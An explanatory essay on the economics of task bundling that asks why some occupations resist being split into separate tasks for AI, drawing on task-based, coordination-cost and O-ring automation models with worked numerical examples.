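# Task bundling and AI agents: why some occupations are hard to split into separate tasks

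## How tasks come to be grouped into jobs

Task bundling is the grouping of separate tasks into a job that one person holds. A paediatrician in general practice talks to the parents, examines the child, orders tests, reads the results, prescribes, writes up the visit and decides whether the family needs a specialist. In most practices one doctor does nearly all of this work, though seven people could share it. The work of electricians, office managers and accounting clerks is bundled in much the same way. Employers usually hire people for whole jobs and only occasionally pay for a single task.

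Why tasks are grouped into jobs has become a practical question, because forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) and employment usually begin with a list of the tasks that AI can do. The longer the list for an occupation, the larger the predicted loss of employment or pay. Garicano, Li and Wu, in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, object that the market puts a price on the whole job, so the effect of AI also depends on how costly the job is to split up. They call a job a "weak" bundle if splitting it costs little and a "strong" bundle if it costs a lot. Their objection holds only if something keeps the tasks of a job together, and economists since Adam Smith have disagreed about what determines how finely work is divided.

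A *task* is a unit of work with its own output, such as reading a scan or drafting a contract. A *step* is the smallest unit of work in a production sequence, and matters only in models that look inside tasks. A *job* is the set of tasks that an employer hires one worker to do, and an *occupation* is a family of similar jobs under one name. *Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or speed up. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, traces the measure's prominence in AI policy to a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues. Exposure does not distinguish *augmentation*, where AI helps and a person still does the task or checks the result, from *automation*, where AI completes the task with no person involved. An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps with tools and little supervision. A program that reads scans takes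 over one task, whereas an agent might also look up the patient's history and write to the specialist. Agents therefore call the grouping of tasks into question in a way that earlier software did not.

### The standard task model

Economists usually analyse automation with the task model, and Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks At Work*, give a current statement of it. Making anything requires many tasks. A smartphone takes design, chip manufacture, assembly, stock control, marketing and a good deal else. Capital (machines and software) can do some of these tasks, and several groups of workers can do them too, each group with its own productivity at each task. Within a single task the candidates are perfect substitutes, so the cheapest one gets all of it. If $q_k(x)$ is what a unit of capital produces on task $x$, $q_g(x)$ what a worker in group $g$ produces, and $w_g$ that worker's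 wage, and if a unit of capital costs 1, then the price of the task is

$$p(x) = \min\left\{\frac{1}{q_k(x)},\ \frac{w_g}{q_g(x)}\right\}$$

with the minimum running over every group of workers. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and checks ten invoices in that time, which comes to $3 an invoice. Software that checks an invoice for $4 gets none of the work, and software that does it for $2 gets all of it. Nothing else in the clerk's day enters the comparison. Automation happens when capital becomes productive enough at a task to cross that line, and the workers on the losing side then compete for other tasks, which pushes down the wages of the people already doing those.

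The model has a good empirical record. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo sorted US workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and place of birth, and followed them from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its relative wage fell by 12% and its hours worked per person fell by 8.2%. Automation and the creation of new tasks together accounted for 67% to 84% of the change in wages between groups. But the groups are defined by demographics rather than occupation. The model contains tasks, prices and kinds of worker but nothing that corresponds to a job, and a worker who loses one task suffers no disruption in the others.

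That omission matters more for some questions than for others. In the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) points out that the distinction between tasks and jobs makes no difference in a simple model with one type of labour. The distinction begins to matter when groups of workers are good at different things, and matters more when the same task plays different roles in different occupations.

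Computers took over the arithmetic for both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Harford (2025) recounts in *Whose job is safe from AI?* that wages then rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks. Arithmetic had been the part of inventory work that needed the most education, and without it the job came closer to stacking shelves. Accounting clerks were left with judgement and problem solving. Autor and Thompson (2026), whose research Harford was describing, conclude in *Expertise* that the effect of automating a task depends on whether removing it raises or lowers the expertise that the remaining tasks require. A forecast based only on a list of automated tasks would have been nearly the same for both occupations.

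Harford attributes the grouping of tasks into jobs to "a variety of unmysterious reasons". AI could weaken some of these reasons without affecting others.

### What fixes the boundary of a job

Differences between people are enough to produce something like jobs. In Rosen's *Substitution and Division of Labour* (2005, reprinted from 1978), output rises when workers specialise in the tasks at which they have a comparative advantage, and an occupation is the set of tasks assigned to one type of worker. Ocampo (2022) represents this idea as a map in *A Task-Based Theory of Occupations with Multidimensional Heterogeneity*. Each task is a point whose position shows how much cognitive and manual skill it requires, and each type of worker is a point on the same map. A plant manager assigns tasks to match workers' skills as closely as possible, given how many workers of each type there are. This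 divides the map into regions, each of which is an occupation. Since there are far more tasks than types of worker, each worker gets a bundle of tasks.

In this model, however, nothing holds the tasks in a region together. When a robot takes over some of them, the borders shift and neighbouring workers gain or lose tasks, but separating the tasks costs nothing. A model must include a cost of dividing work to explain why a task might be hard to remove.

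Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, a paper first published in 1992, supplied one. They start with identical workers, on the view that practice creates most of the differences between people. Producing a good requires every task in a long series, and a team of $n$ people divides the series equally, so that each person's job covers a fraction $1/n$ of it. A surgeon who operates every day has more reason to invest in surgical skill than a doctor who operates twice a year, because the surgeon will use the skill for more hours. Output per member, $B(n)$, therefore grows as the team gets larger and the jobs narrower. So does the cost of coordination per member, $C(n)$. People shirk more when their share of the output is small, any one of them can hold up the rest, and messages go astray. The best team makes $B(n) - C(n)$ as large as possible,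 which happens where

$$B'(n) = C'(n)$$

In words, the firm keeps dividing the work until the gain per member from one more specialist equals the extra coordination cost per member.

The best team size depends strongly on the cost of coordination. Suppose gains per member rise with the square root of team size and coordination costs per member rise in proportion to it, so that net output per member is $\sqrt{n} - \lambda n$, where $\lambda$ is the unit cost of coordination. Setting the two slopes equal gives $1/(2\sqrt{n}) = \lambda$, so the best team size is $n^* = 1/(4\lambda^2)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best team has 25 people, each job covers 4% of the tasks, and net output per member is 2.5. One person working alone would produce 0.9, and in a team of 100, coordination costs would cancel out the entire gain. Halving the unit cost to 0.05 raises the best team size to 100 and shrinks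 each job to 1% of the tasks. At a unit cost of 0.5, it would be best for one person to do every task.

This explains why most paediatricians treat many diseases. Doctors who each treated a single childhood disease would know more about it, but parents often do not know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several doctors to find out. Becker and Murphy add that specialists do exist for childhood cancers and liver diseases, which require enough knowledge to make specialising worthwhile. They make the same point about historians, who would become more expert if each studied only a few years of the past, but would then have to consult one another constantly about what came before and after.

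Becker and Murphy question Smith's view that specialisation is limited mainly by the size of the market. Using his example of pin making, they argue that England's several pin factories could have merged and divided the work further if a bigger market was all they lacked. They concede that such cases have other interpretations, such as each factory serving its own local market. In their account, growing knowledge also pushes towards narrower jobs because it makes time spent on a speciality more productive. They estimate that at most about 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with more than 75% of US physicians when they wrote.

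In the worked case, halving the coordination cost doubles net output, but the size of that effect comes from the exponents and may differ in real firms. Adenbaum estimated a model of specialisation on Brazilian manufacturing firms and found that removing specialisation altogether would cut the sector's output by 9.6%, while a simulated reduction in the cost of specialisation would add only 1.2%. Firms may already have most of the gain from specialisation.

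Becker and Murphy treat coordination cost as a single quantity that grows with the size of the team. Part of it is *hand-off cost*, the time and context lost when work passes from one worker or machine to another. Another part comes from conflicting interests, as when workers shirk. Dessein and Santos (2006), in *Adaptive Organizations*, looked more closely at the part that comes from communication, and their results are less clear-cut.

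In Dessein and Santos's model, whoever does a task learns something about it that nobody else can see, such as that a customer wants a change or a part is late. The worker can then adjust or stick to the plan. Adjusting improves that task but disrupts every other task that has to fit with it, unless the people doing those tasks hear of the change. Dessein and Santos cite camera design at Kodak, where groups working in parallel from one basic design improved their own parts without telling the others, and the parts then did not fit. A worker who does both tasks avoids this problem because nobody has to send a message.

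Write $n$ for the number of tasks, $t$ for the number each worker holds, $p$ for the chance that a message gets through, and $\phi$ and $\beta$ for the importance of adapting and of fitting together. The share of any surprise to which a worker responds is then

$$\frac{\phi}{\phi + \beta\,(n-t)(1-p)}$$

When there are twelve equally weighted tasks and workers cannot communicate, a worker with one task responds to a twelfth of the surprise and otherwise follows the plan. A worker with six tasks responds to a seventh of it, and a worker with all twelve responds to all of it.

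Uncertainty favours broad jobs. The more often circumstances change, the more a firm gains from letting people respond, and they can respond safely only if they hold the connected tasks themselves. On an assembly line, jobs can be tiny even though the tasks depend on one another completely, because everyone follows a script and there is nothing to communicate. This conclusion depends on the model's assumptions. Dessein and Santos note that in an earlier model by Geanakoplos and Milgrom, where managers have limited time to gather information, more uncertainty leads to more specialisation.

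Better communication can favour either narrower or broader jobs. It makes specialists easier to coordinate, which favours narrower jobs, as Becker and Murphy's reasoning would suggest. It also makes it worthwhile to let workers depart from the plan, which creates more to coordinate and so favours broader jobs. Dessein and Santos compare this to a fall in price that raises total spending because people buy so much more. Which effect is larger depends on how well the firm already communicates. Under their formulas, again with twelve tasks and equal weights, improving communication strengthens the case for giving each worker two tasks instead of one until about nine messages in ten get through, and weakens it after that.

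They offered the theory to explain why, in the 1990s, firms that invested in information technology also tended to adopt broader jobs and more teamwork. It explains this pattern better than a simple fall in coordination costs does. The direct evidence is thin. One study of Japanese and American firms found more specialisation where tasks were more interdependent, but only at the 10% significance level. Still, the theory shows that jobs could become either narrower or broader if AI makes it easier to pass information around a firm. The fourfold result above holds only while the amount of improvising stays fixed. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that AI can change how tasks are grouped into jobs just by reducing the loss of context, without automating any task.

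### Task bundles and skill bundles

A task bundle is the set of tasks grouped into one job, and an employer who finds a better arrangement can change it. A *skill bundle* is the set of skills that one person has and cannot sell separately, so an employer cannot split it by reorganising work. The two are easy to confuse because a separate body of economics uses "bundling" and "unbundling" to refer to skills.

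Heckman and Scheinkman (1987), in *The Importance of Bundling in a Gorman-Lancaster Model of Earnings*, asked when a skill would earn the same price in every sector of the economy, and found evidence against such uniform prices in the US. In an ordinary market, a price difference tends to disappear because people buy where the good is cheap and sell where it is expensive. Suppose engineering firms pay $10 for a unit of analytical skill and $2 for a unit of persuasiveness, while sales firms pay $4 and $9. Someone with one unit of analytical skill and three of persuasiveness would earn $16 in engineering and $31 in sales, so they choose sales. Their analytical skill earns $4 there, though an engineering firm would pay $10 for it. The gap persists because the engineering firm cannot hire that skill separately while the person's persuasiveness stays in sales.

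Edmond and Mongey (2021), in *Unbundling Labor*, show that when occupations use skills in similar enough proportions, workers become interchangeable between them and each skill settles at one price across those occupations, even though workers still cannot sell their skills separately. Comparing 2003–2009 with 2010–2018, they found that low-skill occupations in the United States had become more alike in the skills they require, and high-skill occupations less alike. Unexplained differences in pay within occupations fell in the low-skill half and rose in the high-skill half, as their theory implies. The draft is preliminary, and a comparison of only two groups of occupations is suggestive evidence at best.

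Choné and Kramarz (2021), in *Matching Workers' Skills and Firms' Technologies*, present a model in which generalists gain and specialists lose when outsourcing, temporary work agencies or new technology let firms buy a skill by itself. At the prices above, a person with two units of each skill earns $24 in engineering or $26 in sales but could earn $38 by selling each skill to its highest bidder, so bundling costs this generalist $12. Specialists already work where their main skill earns the most, and a separate market for that skill erodes their premium.

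Choné and Kramarz have in mind people selling their own skills. AI that supplies something close to one human skill would also create a separate market for that skill, but generalists would then face a cheap competitor there and might not see the gain that Choné and Kramarz describe. Removing a task from a job and supplying a skill without a worker are different changes that benefit different groups, even when the same software does both.

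### Three ways AI can reduce a job

Employment in an occupation can fall because of AI by three routes, and the cost of separating tasks matters differently on each.

*Unbundling* moves one or more tasks out of a job to another worker or a machine, while a person keeps the rest. The firm may then regroup the remaining tasks into new jobs, which is called *rebundling*. Unbundling involves a trade-off between specialisation and coordination. Software that reads a scan more cheaply than a paediatrician is worth using only if the saving exceeds the cost of handing the case over and getting it back. Unbundling can eliminate jobs even if AI cannot do any whole job. For example, if ten paediatricians each hand over a fifth of their work, the handovers take no time, and the number of patients stays the same, eight paediatricians can do the remaining work.

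In *whole-job replacement*, AI takes over every task in a job, so the tasks do not have to be divided between a person and a machine. A doctor who examines a child uses what they learned to choose a treatment, without having to state it all. This makes it hard to split the two tasks between a doctor and a machine, but it does not protect the doctor from a system that does both. Such a system still needs hand-offs with nurses, hospitals and parents, as the human doctor did.

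The remaining route is *competition from a differently organised firm*. A new firm uses different machines and divides the work into different jobs, sells a similar service, and takes customers from firms that keep the old jobs. In their slides, Edmond and Mongey compare a café of 1970 with a Starbucks of 2020. Autor cites ride-hailing as a case where technology removed expertise from the work but labour remained. Taxi companies did not have to redesign the driver's job for this to happen. A medical practice could correctly judge that its paediatricians' tasks are too costly to separate and still lose patients to a clinic that never grouped the tasks that way.

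## The view that costly separation protects jobs

Garicano, Li and Wu's case that costly separation protects jobs builds on Ronald Coase's work on firms, as Coy explains in *May Your Job Be Messy*. In 1937, Coase asked why firms exist when people could contract with one another for everything, and answered that coordinating through markets is expensive. The three economists apply the same reasoning to a single job, and develop it further in their book, *Messy Jobs*. CAMO (2026), a University of Hong Kong research centre that Li directs, launched the book in June 2026.

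### One AI, two uses

The model that Garicano and colleagues build has a job with two tasks, one of which AI can help with. The firm can leave both tasks with the worker and let AI assist with the first, or it can have AI supply the first task alone and pay a person for the second. A stripped-down version of the choice, with the wage held fixed, needs only a comparison of costs. Let $w$ be the hourly wage, $t$ the hours the first task takes a person with AI's help, $a$ the price of that help, $m$ the price of AI that does the task alone, and $s$ the cost of separating the two tasks. The firm unbundles the job if

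$$m + s < a + wt$$

Suppose an accountant who earns $60 an hour spends 40 minutes entering a client's figures and 20 minutes giving advice, so a tax return costs $60. Software that costs $2 a return halves the time she spends on entry, cutting the total to $42. Software that does all the entry itself costs $4 a return. With $20 for her advice, the total is $24 plus the cost of separating the tasks, which here is the time she needs to get to know figures she didn't enter. Unbundling therefore pays only if this takes less than 18 minutes, or $18 of her time. If it takes four minutes, the bundle is weak and the return costs $28. If it takes 30 minutes, the bundle is strong and the return costs $54, so the firm does better to leave both tasks with the accountant.

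Good assistance makes unbundling less attractive. If the helper cut data entry to five minutes, handing it over completely would save so little more that a $3 separation cost would be enough to keep the tasks in one job.

In the weak case each return takes 24 minutes of human work instead of 60, but that need not mean fewer accountants. Garicano and colleagues find that AI displaces labour in weak bundles only once demand for the product is sufficiently inelastic, meaning that a lower price brings in few extra sales. If competition passes the whole saving on to clients, total hours of accounting work fall by 41% when a 1% fall in price raises sales by about 0.5%, but rise by 25% when it raises sales by about 1.5%. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, reads the result as a matter of timing, with weak-bundle jobs holding up while customers keep buying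 more of the cheaper output and declining when they have nearly all they want. Garicano gave examples of both conditions in an interview with Mounk, *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. People might have whole-body scans every six months if scans were cheap enough, whereas farming employed fewer workers as it became more productive because "people's stomachs didn't grow".

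The two cases also differ in how much of the customer's money goes to workers. In the strong case, a person still sells the whole service, and workers receive $40 of the $42. In the weak case, they receive $24 of the $28, and the wage may also fall. According to the summary of a July 2026 talk in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano regards unbundling as the real threat to workers. AI takes over tasks until little of the job remains, more people can do what is left, and pay falls. The tax example omits this loss because it holds the wage fixed.

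### Why separation can be expensive

In *The task is not the job*, a Silicon Continent essay for general readers, Garicano names three traits that make a bundle stronger. One is unpredictable demand. If a firm knew in advance which tasks a customer would need, it could send each to the right worker or machine. But a call about a billing error may turn out, partway through, to involve a much harder problem with the account.

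Garicano's example is a leading customer-service company in Hangzhou, where Wu spent time. After two years of using an AI model built for its industry, the company still depended on human agents to notice what customers left unsaid and to prevent the kind of exchange that ends up on social media. A senior manager told Wu that separating this work from routine enquiries would require "frequent switches between the AI and human modes", which would take too much coordination.

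How often calls switch between AI and people matters a good deal. Imagine 100 calls, of which 80 are routine and take a person five minutes each, while 20 are difficult and take fifteen. People handling all of them need 700 minutes. If AI answers every call and passes on the difficult ones, people need 300 minutes plus switching time. If each difficult call needs one four-minute switch, that adds 80 minutes, and the firm still saves almost half of its labour. The saving disappears only if each difficult call needs five switches, or if the firm loses a lot of business because customers are mishandled. The Hangzhou manager may well have been describing such conditions, but Garicano gives no count of switches and no staffing figures, so the case supports the mechanism without showing how large its effect is.

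Evidence from other customer-service operations is mixed. Klarna, a payments company, replaced most of its service representatives with AI in 2024 and later brought people back because the AI struggled with complex problems, according to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*. The reversal reflects the limits of AI in 2024 at least as much as the cost of hand-offs. A case study from CAMO, Li's own centre, describes the service centre of the restaurant company Yum China, where dissatisfaction has fallen since an AI agent was introduced. The service centre's performance now depends on how fast its staff can update the agent rather than on how quickly human agents gain experience. Customer service is evidently not a strong bundle everywhere.

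The second trait is learning spillovers, which occur when doing one task makes a worker better at another. A radiologist who has talked to the patient and reviewed the clinical record reads the scan better than a colleague who sees only the image. How much this protects the job depends on what the radiologist learned. Someone can write down a fact, such as an old injury, and give it to the machine along with the scan, but an impression that the radiologist cannot easily put into words is lost when the tasks are separated.

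The third trait comes from Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who asked in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972) why people work in firms under supervision. When two men lift heavy cargo into a truck together, no one can tell from the total weight loaded how much each man contributed, so either can slack at the other's expense. Alchian and Demsetz's remedy was a monitor who keeps whatever is left after paying the team members and therefore has a reason to watch them carefully.

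Garicano applies the problem to a document that AI drafts and a person signs. If the document is wrong, the client cannot easily tell whether the draft or the review was at fault, and banks, regulators and boards want someone to hold responsible. Giving one person the whole job makes that person responsible. But this differs from the original argument, in which the difficulty was that people shirk. That motive does not apply to software, and a firm can keep a record of every draft and correction, which may make the two contributions easier to tell apart than those of two men lifting a crate. The question of who should bear the blame remains, and Garicano treats it more fully in a separate argument about authority.

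Messiness of this kind does not protect every job. Coy reports that Garicano made an exception for shop greeters and receptionists, whose visitors all want something different but whose work makes few cognitive demands, so a kiosk can replace them. In the talk, Garicano described an "autonomy threshold", the level of ability at which AI can finish the work alone, as a self-driving car can and cruise control cannot. AI below the threshold remains an assistant. Bundling raises the threshold, but it is still low for receptionists despite the variety in their work.

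### Travel agents, accountants and clerks

Garicano's first historical example is travel agents. Citing Ernie Tedeschi of Stripe Economics, Garicano puts their employment at more than 60% below its peak in the dot-com years. Booking websites took over searching for flights, comparing hotel rates and issuing tickets, which were easy to separate from the agent. The agents who stayed moved upmarket, charging planning fees and joining luxury networks that offer upgrades and personal itineraries. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano concludes that the survivors earn more because automation removed the weak part of the job and they kept the strong part.

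One reader of Silicon Continent replied that the rise in average pay may reflect which agents left. Suppose that in 2000 forty of every hundred agents earned 110% of the private-sector average and the other sixty earned about 72%, which gives the recorded average of 87%. If the sixty then lost their jobs and the pay of the forty fell to 99%, the average would rise to the recorded 99%, even though all hundred agents had lost either their jobs or some of their relative pay. Only records that follow the same agents over time could rule this out. Garicano also says that the remaining agents earn more per hour, but weekly earnings cannot establish this because agents may be working longer weeks.

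Some theory supports the objection. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models occupations as bundles of tasks and lets workers with different mixes of skills choose among them. When automation changes the tasks in a job, the effects on earnings are large and differ widely across workers. Travel agents who were good at ticketing would have fared very differently from those who were good at planning honeymoons, and average earnings among the agents who remain would be a poor measure of how either group fared.

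Even if the pay gains were real, something other than bundling could explain them. Neil Thompson, Autor's co-author on expertise, says in MIT FutureTech's *The megamanager era* that wages for the remaining workers tend to rise when automation removes the less expert parts of a job. Issuing tickets takes less expertise than planning an elaborate trip, so automating it could by itself have raised the pay of those who stayed, whether or not the rest of the job was hard to divide.

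Garicano also contrasts accountants with bookkeeping clerks. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, as Garicano cites it, now counts 1.6 million of them, with median pay of $81,680, and projects 5% growth through 2034. It projects a 6% decline over the decade for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks. Garicano's explanation is that recording transactions and reconciling ledgers is a weak bundle, while an accountant applies tax law to a particular client, signs the audit and bears the legal risk.

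The accountants' survival so far is evidence against treating a high automation score as a forecast that an occupation will disappear. The projections are weaker evidence because they are only the Bureau's expectations for the next decade. The two occupations also differ in expertise, licensing and legal duties, as well as in how easily their tasks can be separated, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of bundling.

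### Recognising a strong bundle in advance

Travel agents illustrate a problem with the theory. Before booking websites, one person searched for fares, issued tickets and advised on where to go, and the job could have seemed like a strong bundle. Garicano calls the part that disappeared weak and the part that survived strong. If survival is the only evidence that a bundle is strong, the claim that strong bundles survive cannot be wrong, and it doesn't help someone choose a career.

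The three traits could make the view testable, since an observer could in principle look for each of them before AI arrives. A firm can count how many cases change character halfway through. It can test whether people read scans better after meeting the patient, and whether an auditor can trace a mistake to its origin. Another sign comes from Gans's model, in which automation inside a job splits the job when the machine has standardised interfaces, and can widen it when running the machine requires context that the worker has. But the exception for receptionists makes the theory harder to test. They strongly show the first trait, yet it doesn't protect them because their work isn't cognitively difficult enough. Adding conditions like this after looking at a case makes the theory fit better but predict less, unless the theory also specifies how much difficulty is enough.

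Researchers have barely begun to measure the cost of separating tasks. Ercole (2026), in *Healthcare AI for Automation or Allocation?*, took descriptions of health-care tasks from O*NET, the US government's occupational database, and had a language model assign each task to one main type of coordination cost. A fair test needs measures like these, which do not depend on what later happens to employment. However, they describe the friction around a task, and a firm would still have to work out what it costs to take that task away from a particular person. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of 750 million Chinese job advertisements, looks at which tasks employers mention together. It warns that a new pairing may reflect stock phrases rather than a change in the work. According to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), direct evidence on how AI is changing task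 bundles within real projects remains limited. Garicano conceded in the July talk that good research on which bundles will survive is lacking, and guessed that the survivors will combine high cognitive and social skills.

Radiology, a favourite example of the bundling view, shows why independent measures matter. Garicano points out that radiologists spend only about 30% of their time looking at scans, and that demand for them has grown despite Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 warning that AI would displace them. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in 2025 that he knew of no identified task at which radiologists still beat AI. He suggested that the picture of jobs as bundles of tasks may be incomplete, because outsiders' lists miss much of what a job involves. Rising employment is equally consistent with the listed tasks being costly to separate and with the most important tasks being missing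 from the list.

Another reader of Silicon Continent objected that a bundle is strong only while its tasks are hard to separate, and that AI able to carry context from one session to the next would make them easy to separate. Garicano's account allows for this. If coordination costs fall, AI does more of the tasks, leaving less and less of the human job. They disagree about how fast those costs will fall, and the two-task model takes the costs as given.

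### When a protected job employs fewer people

A job can stay whole while the number of people who hold it falls. In the strong version of the tax example, the accountant keeps both tasks, but each return takes 40 minutes instead of an hour. With the same weak response to price as before, total hours fall by 20%. That is about half the loss in the weak version, but it still removes one accountant in five if working hours stay the same. With the stronger response, hours rise by 14%, compared with 25% in the weak version. Bundling therefore reduces both job losses and job gains from AI, and which of the two occurs depends on demand. Headcount would be safer if AI improved the advice and left the time per return unchanged. Garicano and colleagues' phrase, that AI "improves performance inside the job", covers both better advice and faster returns.

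Garicano's examples have the same problem. A nurse practitioner with AI support may handle cases that once required a doctor, and an entrepreneur with AI tools may run a company that once required a team, "without either being displaced". The nurse and the entrepreneur keep their jobs, but the doctor has fewer cases and the team is no longer employed. Gans reaches a similar formal result, that a bundle can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to perform the automated task. By this reasoning, the accountant's strong bundle might partly explain the decline in clerks' jobs, since an accountant who can produce the ledger with AI has less need for a clerk.

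Mounk put a version of this to Garicano, asking what would happen if demand for white-collar work fell by 25% or 30% over ten or twenty years. Garicano accepted that the transition could be hard and compared it to the decades after 1790, when British wages stagnated during industrialisation. He then pointed to sources of employment outside the threatened jobs, including industries that AI hardly touches, those such as health and energy where lower prices would bring in many more customers, and kinds of work that nobody has thought of yet. He also listed jobs in which people direct and judge, the only item that depends on bundling. The others could keep total employment up even if every bundle were weak, but they would do little to help an accountant whose clients wanted no more tax returns than before.

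A further doubt concerns pay, and one of the theory's authors helped raise it. In a model of contracts and incentives that Fahn, Li and Sun published in April 2026, AI can lower wages and leave workers worse off by eroding the premium that good jobs carry over the alternatives. In some cases it also lowers profits, and workers who are free to adopt the AI on their own do so even when they and their employers both end up worse off.

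## The view that complementary tasks protect jobs until most are automated

Garicano and colleagues' argument depends on the cost of taking a task away from a worker. A second argument holds even if separation costs nothing, because it depends on how the worker uses the time that a machine frees. Suppose the tasks in a job are complements, so that doing one well raises the value of doing the others well. If a machine takes over three of a worker's four tasks, the worker can do the fourth better and may become more valuable to the employer. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) formalize this argument in *O-Ring Automation*, building on a much older model of production.

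### Production in which qualities multiply

Michael Kremer published that model in 1993 and named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *O-ring production* the qualities of tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the whole. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022), in *The Remainder Effect*, write the relation as

$$Y = V \prod_{i=1}^{N} q_i$$

where $Y$ is actual output, $V$ is what the firm would produce if nothing went wrong, and $q_i$ is the quality of task $i$, from 0 for complete failure to 1 for perfect work. If a product needs ten tasks and workers get each one right 99% of the time, about 90% of the potential output survives. At 95% per task, only 60% does. More work of poor quality often cannot make up the difference. As Bessen and colleagues put it, two mediocre surgeons are not equivalent to one surgeon whose patients survive twice as often.

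Multiplication also means that improving one task adds more to output when the other tasks are done well. Raising one task's quality from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.09 to output if the only other task has quality 0.9, but 0.03 if it has quality 0.3. Autor applied this to automation in a 2015 article that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes at length. Autor argued that a machine that makes some steps of a process cheaper or more reliable raises the value of the remaining human steps.

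### What a worker gains from doing fewer things

Gans and Goldfarb add a worker with limited time. Imas sets out their model in full. A job has $n$ tasks and the worker has $h$ hours. Spending $h_s$ hours on task $s$ produces quality $a h_s$, where $a$ is the worker's productivity, the same for every task. For any task, the firm can instead pay $r$ to rent a machine that delivers quality $\theta$ and takes none of the worker's time. The model assumes the boundary of the job is fixed. Gans drops this assumption in separate work.

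The worker does best to divide the hours equally among the tasks that remain. If machines do $k$ of the tasks, output is

$$Y_k = \theta^k \left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

and this exceeds what the worker produced alone if

$$\theta > \frac{ah}{n}\left(\frac{n-k}{n}\right)^{\frac{n-k}{k}}$$

The first factor on the right, $ah/n$, is the quality the worker used to achieve on each task. The second factor is less than 1 as long as the worker keeps at least one task. A machine can therefore perform worse than the worker did and still raise output, because the worker gets better at the remaining tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

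In a hypothetical job with four tasks, the quality of a manual task equals the share of time the worker spends on it, and the quality of an automated task is 0.5.

| Tasks done by machine | Worker's time on each remaining task | Output | Machine quality above which this step raises output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0.0039 | – |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.0185 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.0625 | 0.148 |
| 3 | all of it | 0.125 | 0.25 |
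| 4 | – | 0.0625 | 1 |

The first machine multiplies output by 4.7. A factor of 2 comes from the machine being twice as good at its task as the worker was, and a factor of 2.4 comes from the worker giving more attention to the other three tasks. Even a machine with a quality of 0.11, less than half the worker's 0.25, would have raised output slightly.

The last human task is the most valuable because the worker now spends the whole day on it and does it perfectly. Giving that task to a machine of quality 0.5 would halve the job's output, even though the same machine was clearly better than a worker who split the day among four tasks. The worker loses this advantage once machine quality passes 1, since there is no more time to add. The threshold of 1 reflects the units used, and a worker who was twice as productive would keep the advantage until machine quality reached 2.

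These results depend heavily on the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. A lawyer who spends eight hours on a client's strategy instead of two may not produce one four times as good. If quality rose only with the square root of the time share, the five outputs in the table would be 0.0625, 0.096, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.0625. Automating the third task would then leave output unchanged, while automating the last would still halve it.

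*Automation Enables Specialization* reports a field experiment in supermarkets that provides some direct evidence for the mechanism. Cashiers usually scan the shopping and take payment, and those in the experiment took longer over payments when they scanned faster. The experimenters rotated cashiers between the usual job and one in which they only scanned. Cashiers scanned more than 10% faster when they did not have to take payments, and neither learning nor a different mix of customers explained the gain. However, this was a gain in speed at a routine task. The mechanism matters most for work such as diagnosis or negotiation, where more time would have to produce better judgement.

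### Several machines at once

Adding prices to the illustration shows why firms might automate several tasks at once. Suppose a day's output of quality 1 would sell for $100,000, the worker costs $300 a day and each machine rents for $3,000 a day. At machine quality 0.5, sales minus rent are $391 with no machines, -$1,148 with one, $250 with two and $3,500 with three. A firm that tried one machine would lose money and might conclude that automation was unprofitable, even though three machines together would be very profitable.

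As machine quality gradually improves, the firm rents no machines until quality reaches about 0.45, when it rents three at once. It changes nothing else until quality reaches about 1.025, when it rents the fourth machine and dismisses the worker. Gans and Goldfarb show that, more generally, firms may need to adopt machines in bundles even when the machines improve smoothly, because automating one task changes the return to automating the others.

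They also show that labour income can rise under partial automation. In the illustration, the most the firm could afford to pay the worker is $391 a day without machines and $3,500 with three machines of quality 0.5. This maximum rises to about $13,500 at machine quality 0.75, then falls because operating without workers has become a serious alternative for the firm. At quality 1 it is $3,000, the rent on the machine that the worker makes unnecessary, and at quality 1.025 it is the $300 wage. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans makes a similar point without numbers. He argues that once full automation is credible, the effect on wages is harder to predict, since the worker may contribute more while the firm's alternative also improves.

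Actual pay may fall below this ceiling, though. If many people can do the last task, competition among them will keep pay near $300 however much the task is worth. Autor and Thompson's question about expertise therefore matters here too, because workers can claim a share of the gain only if few others can do the remaining task.

In the Marginal Revolution blog post *O-Ring Automation* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen read the paper more optimistically, as further reason to think that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. That goes beyond the paper's result, because labour income can rise while labour's share falls, as happens in the illustration. The worker could receive up to 100% of sales without machines, but at most 28% ($3,500 of $12,500) with three machines of quality 0.5, because the rest goes on rent.

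### When giving up a task makes the others worse

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker who gives up one task does the others better. Trammell (2026), in *Workflows and Automation*, considers how the worker might do them worse because of lost learning spillovers, one of Garicano's three traits of a strong bundle. Trammell suggests that these spillovers may be why employers buy jobs rather than tasks. For example, an accountant who no longer prepares tax returns might gradually get worse at noticing what is unusual about a client's affairs, and so give poorer advice.

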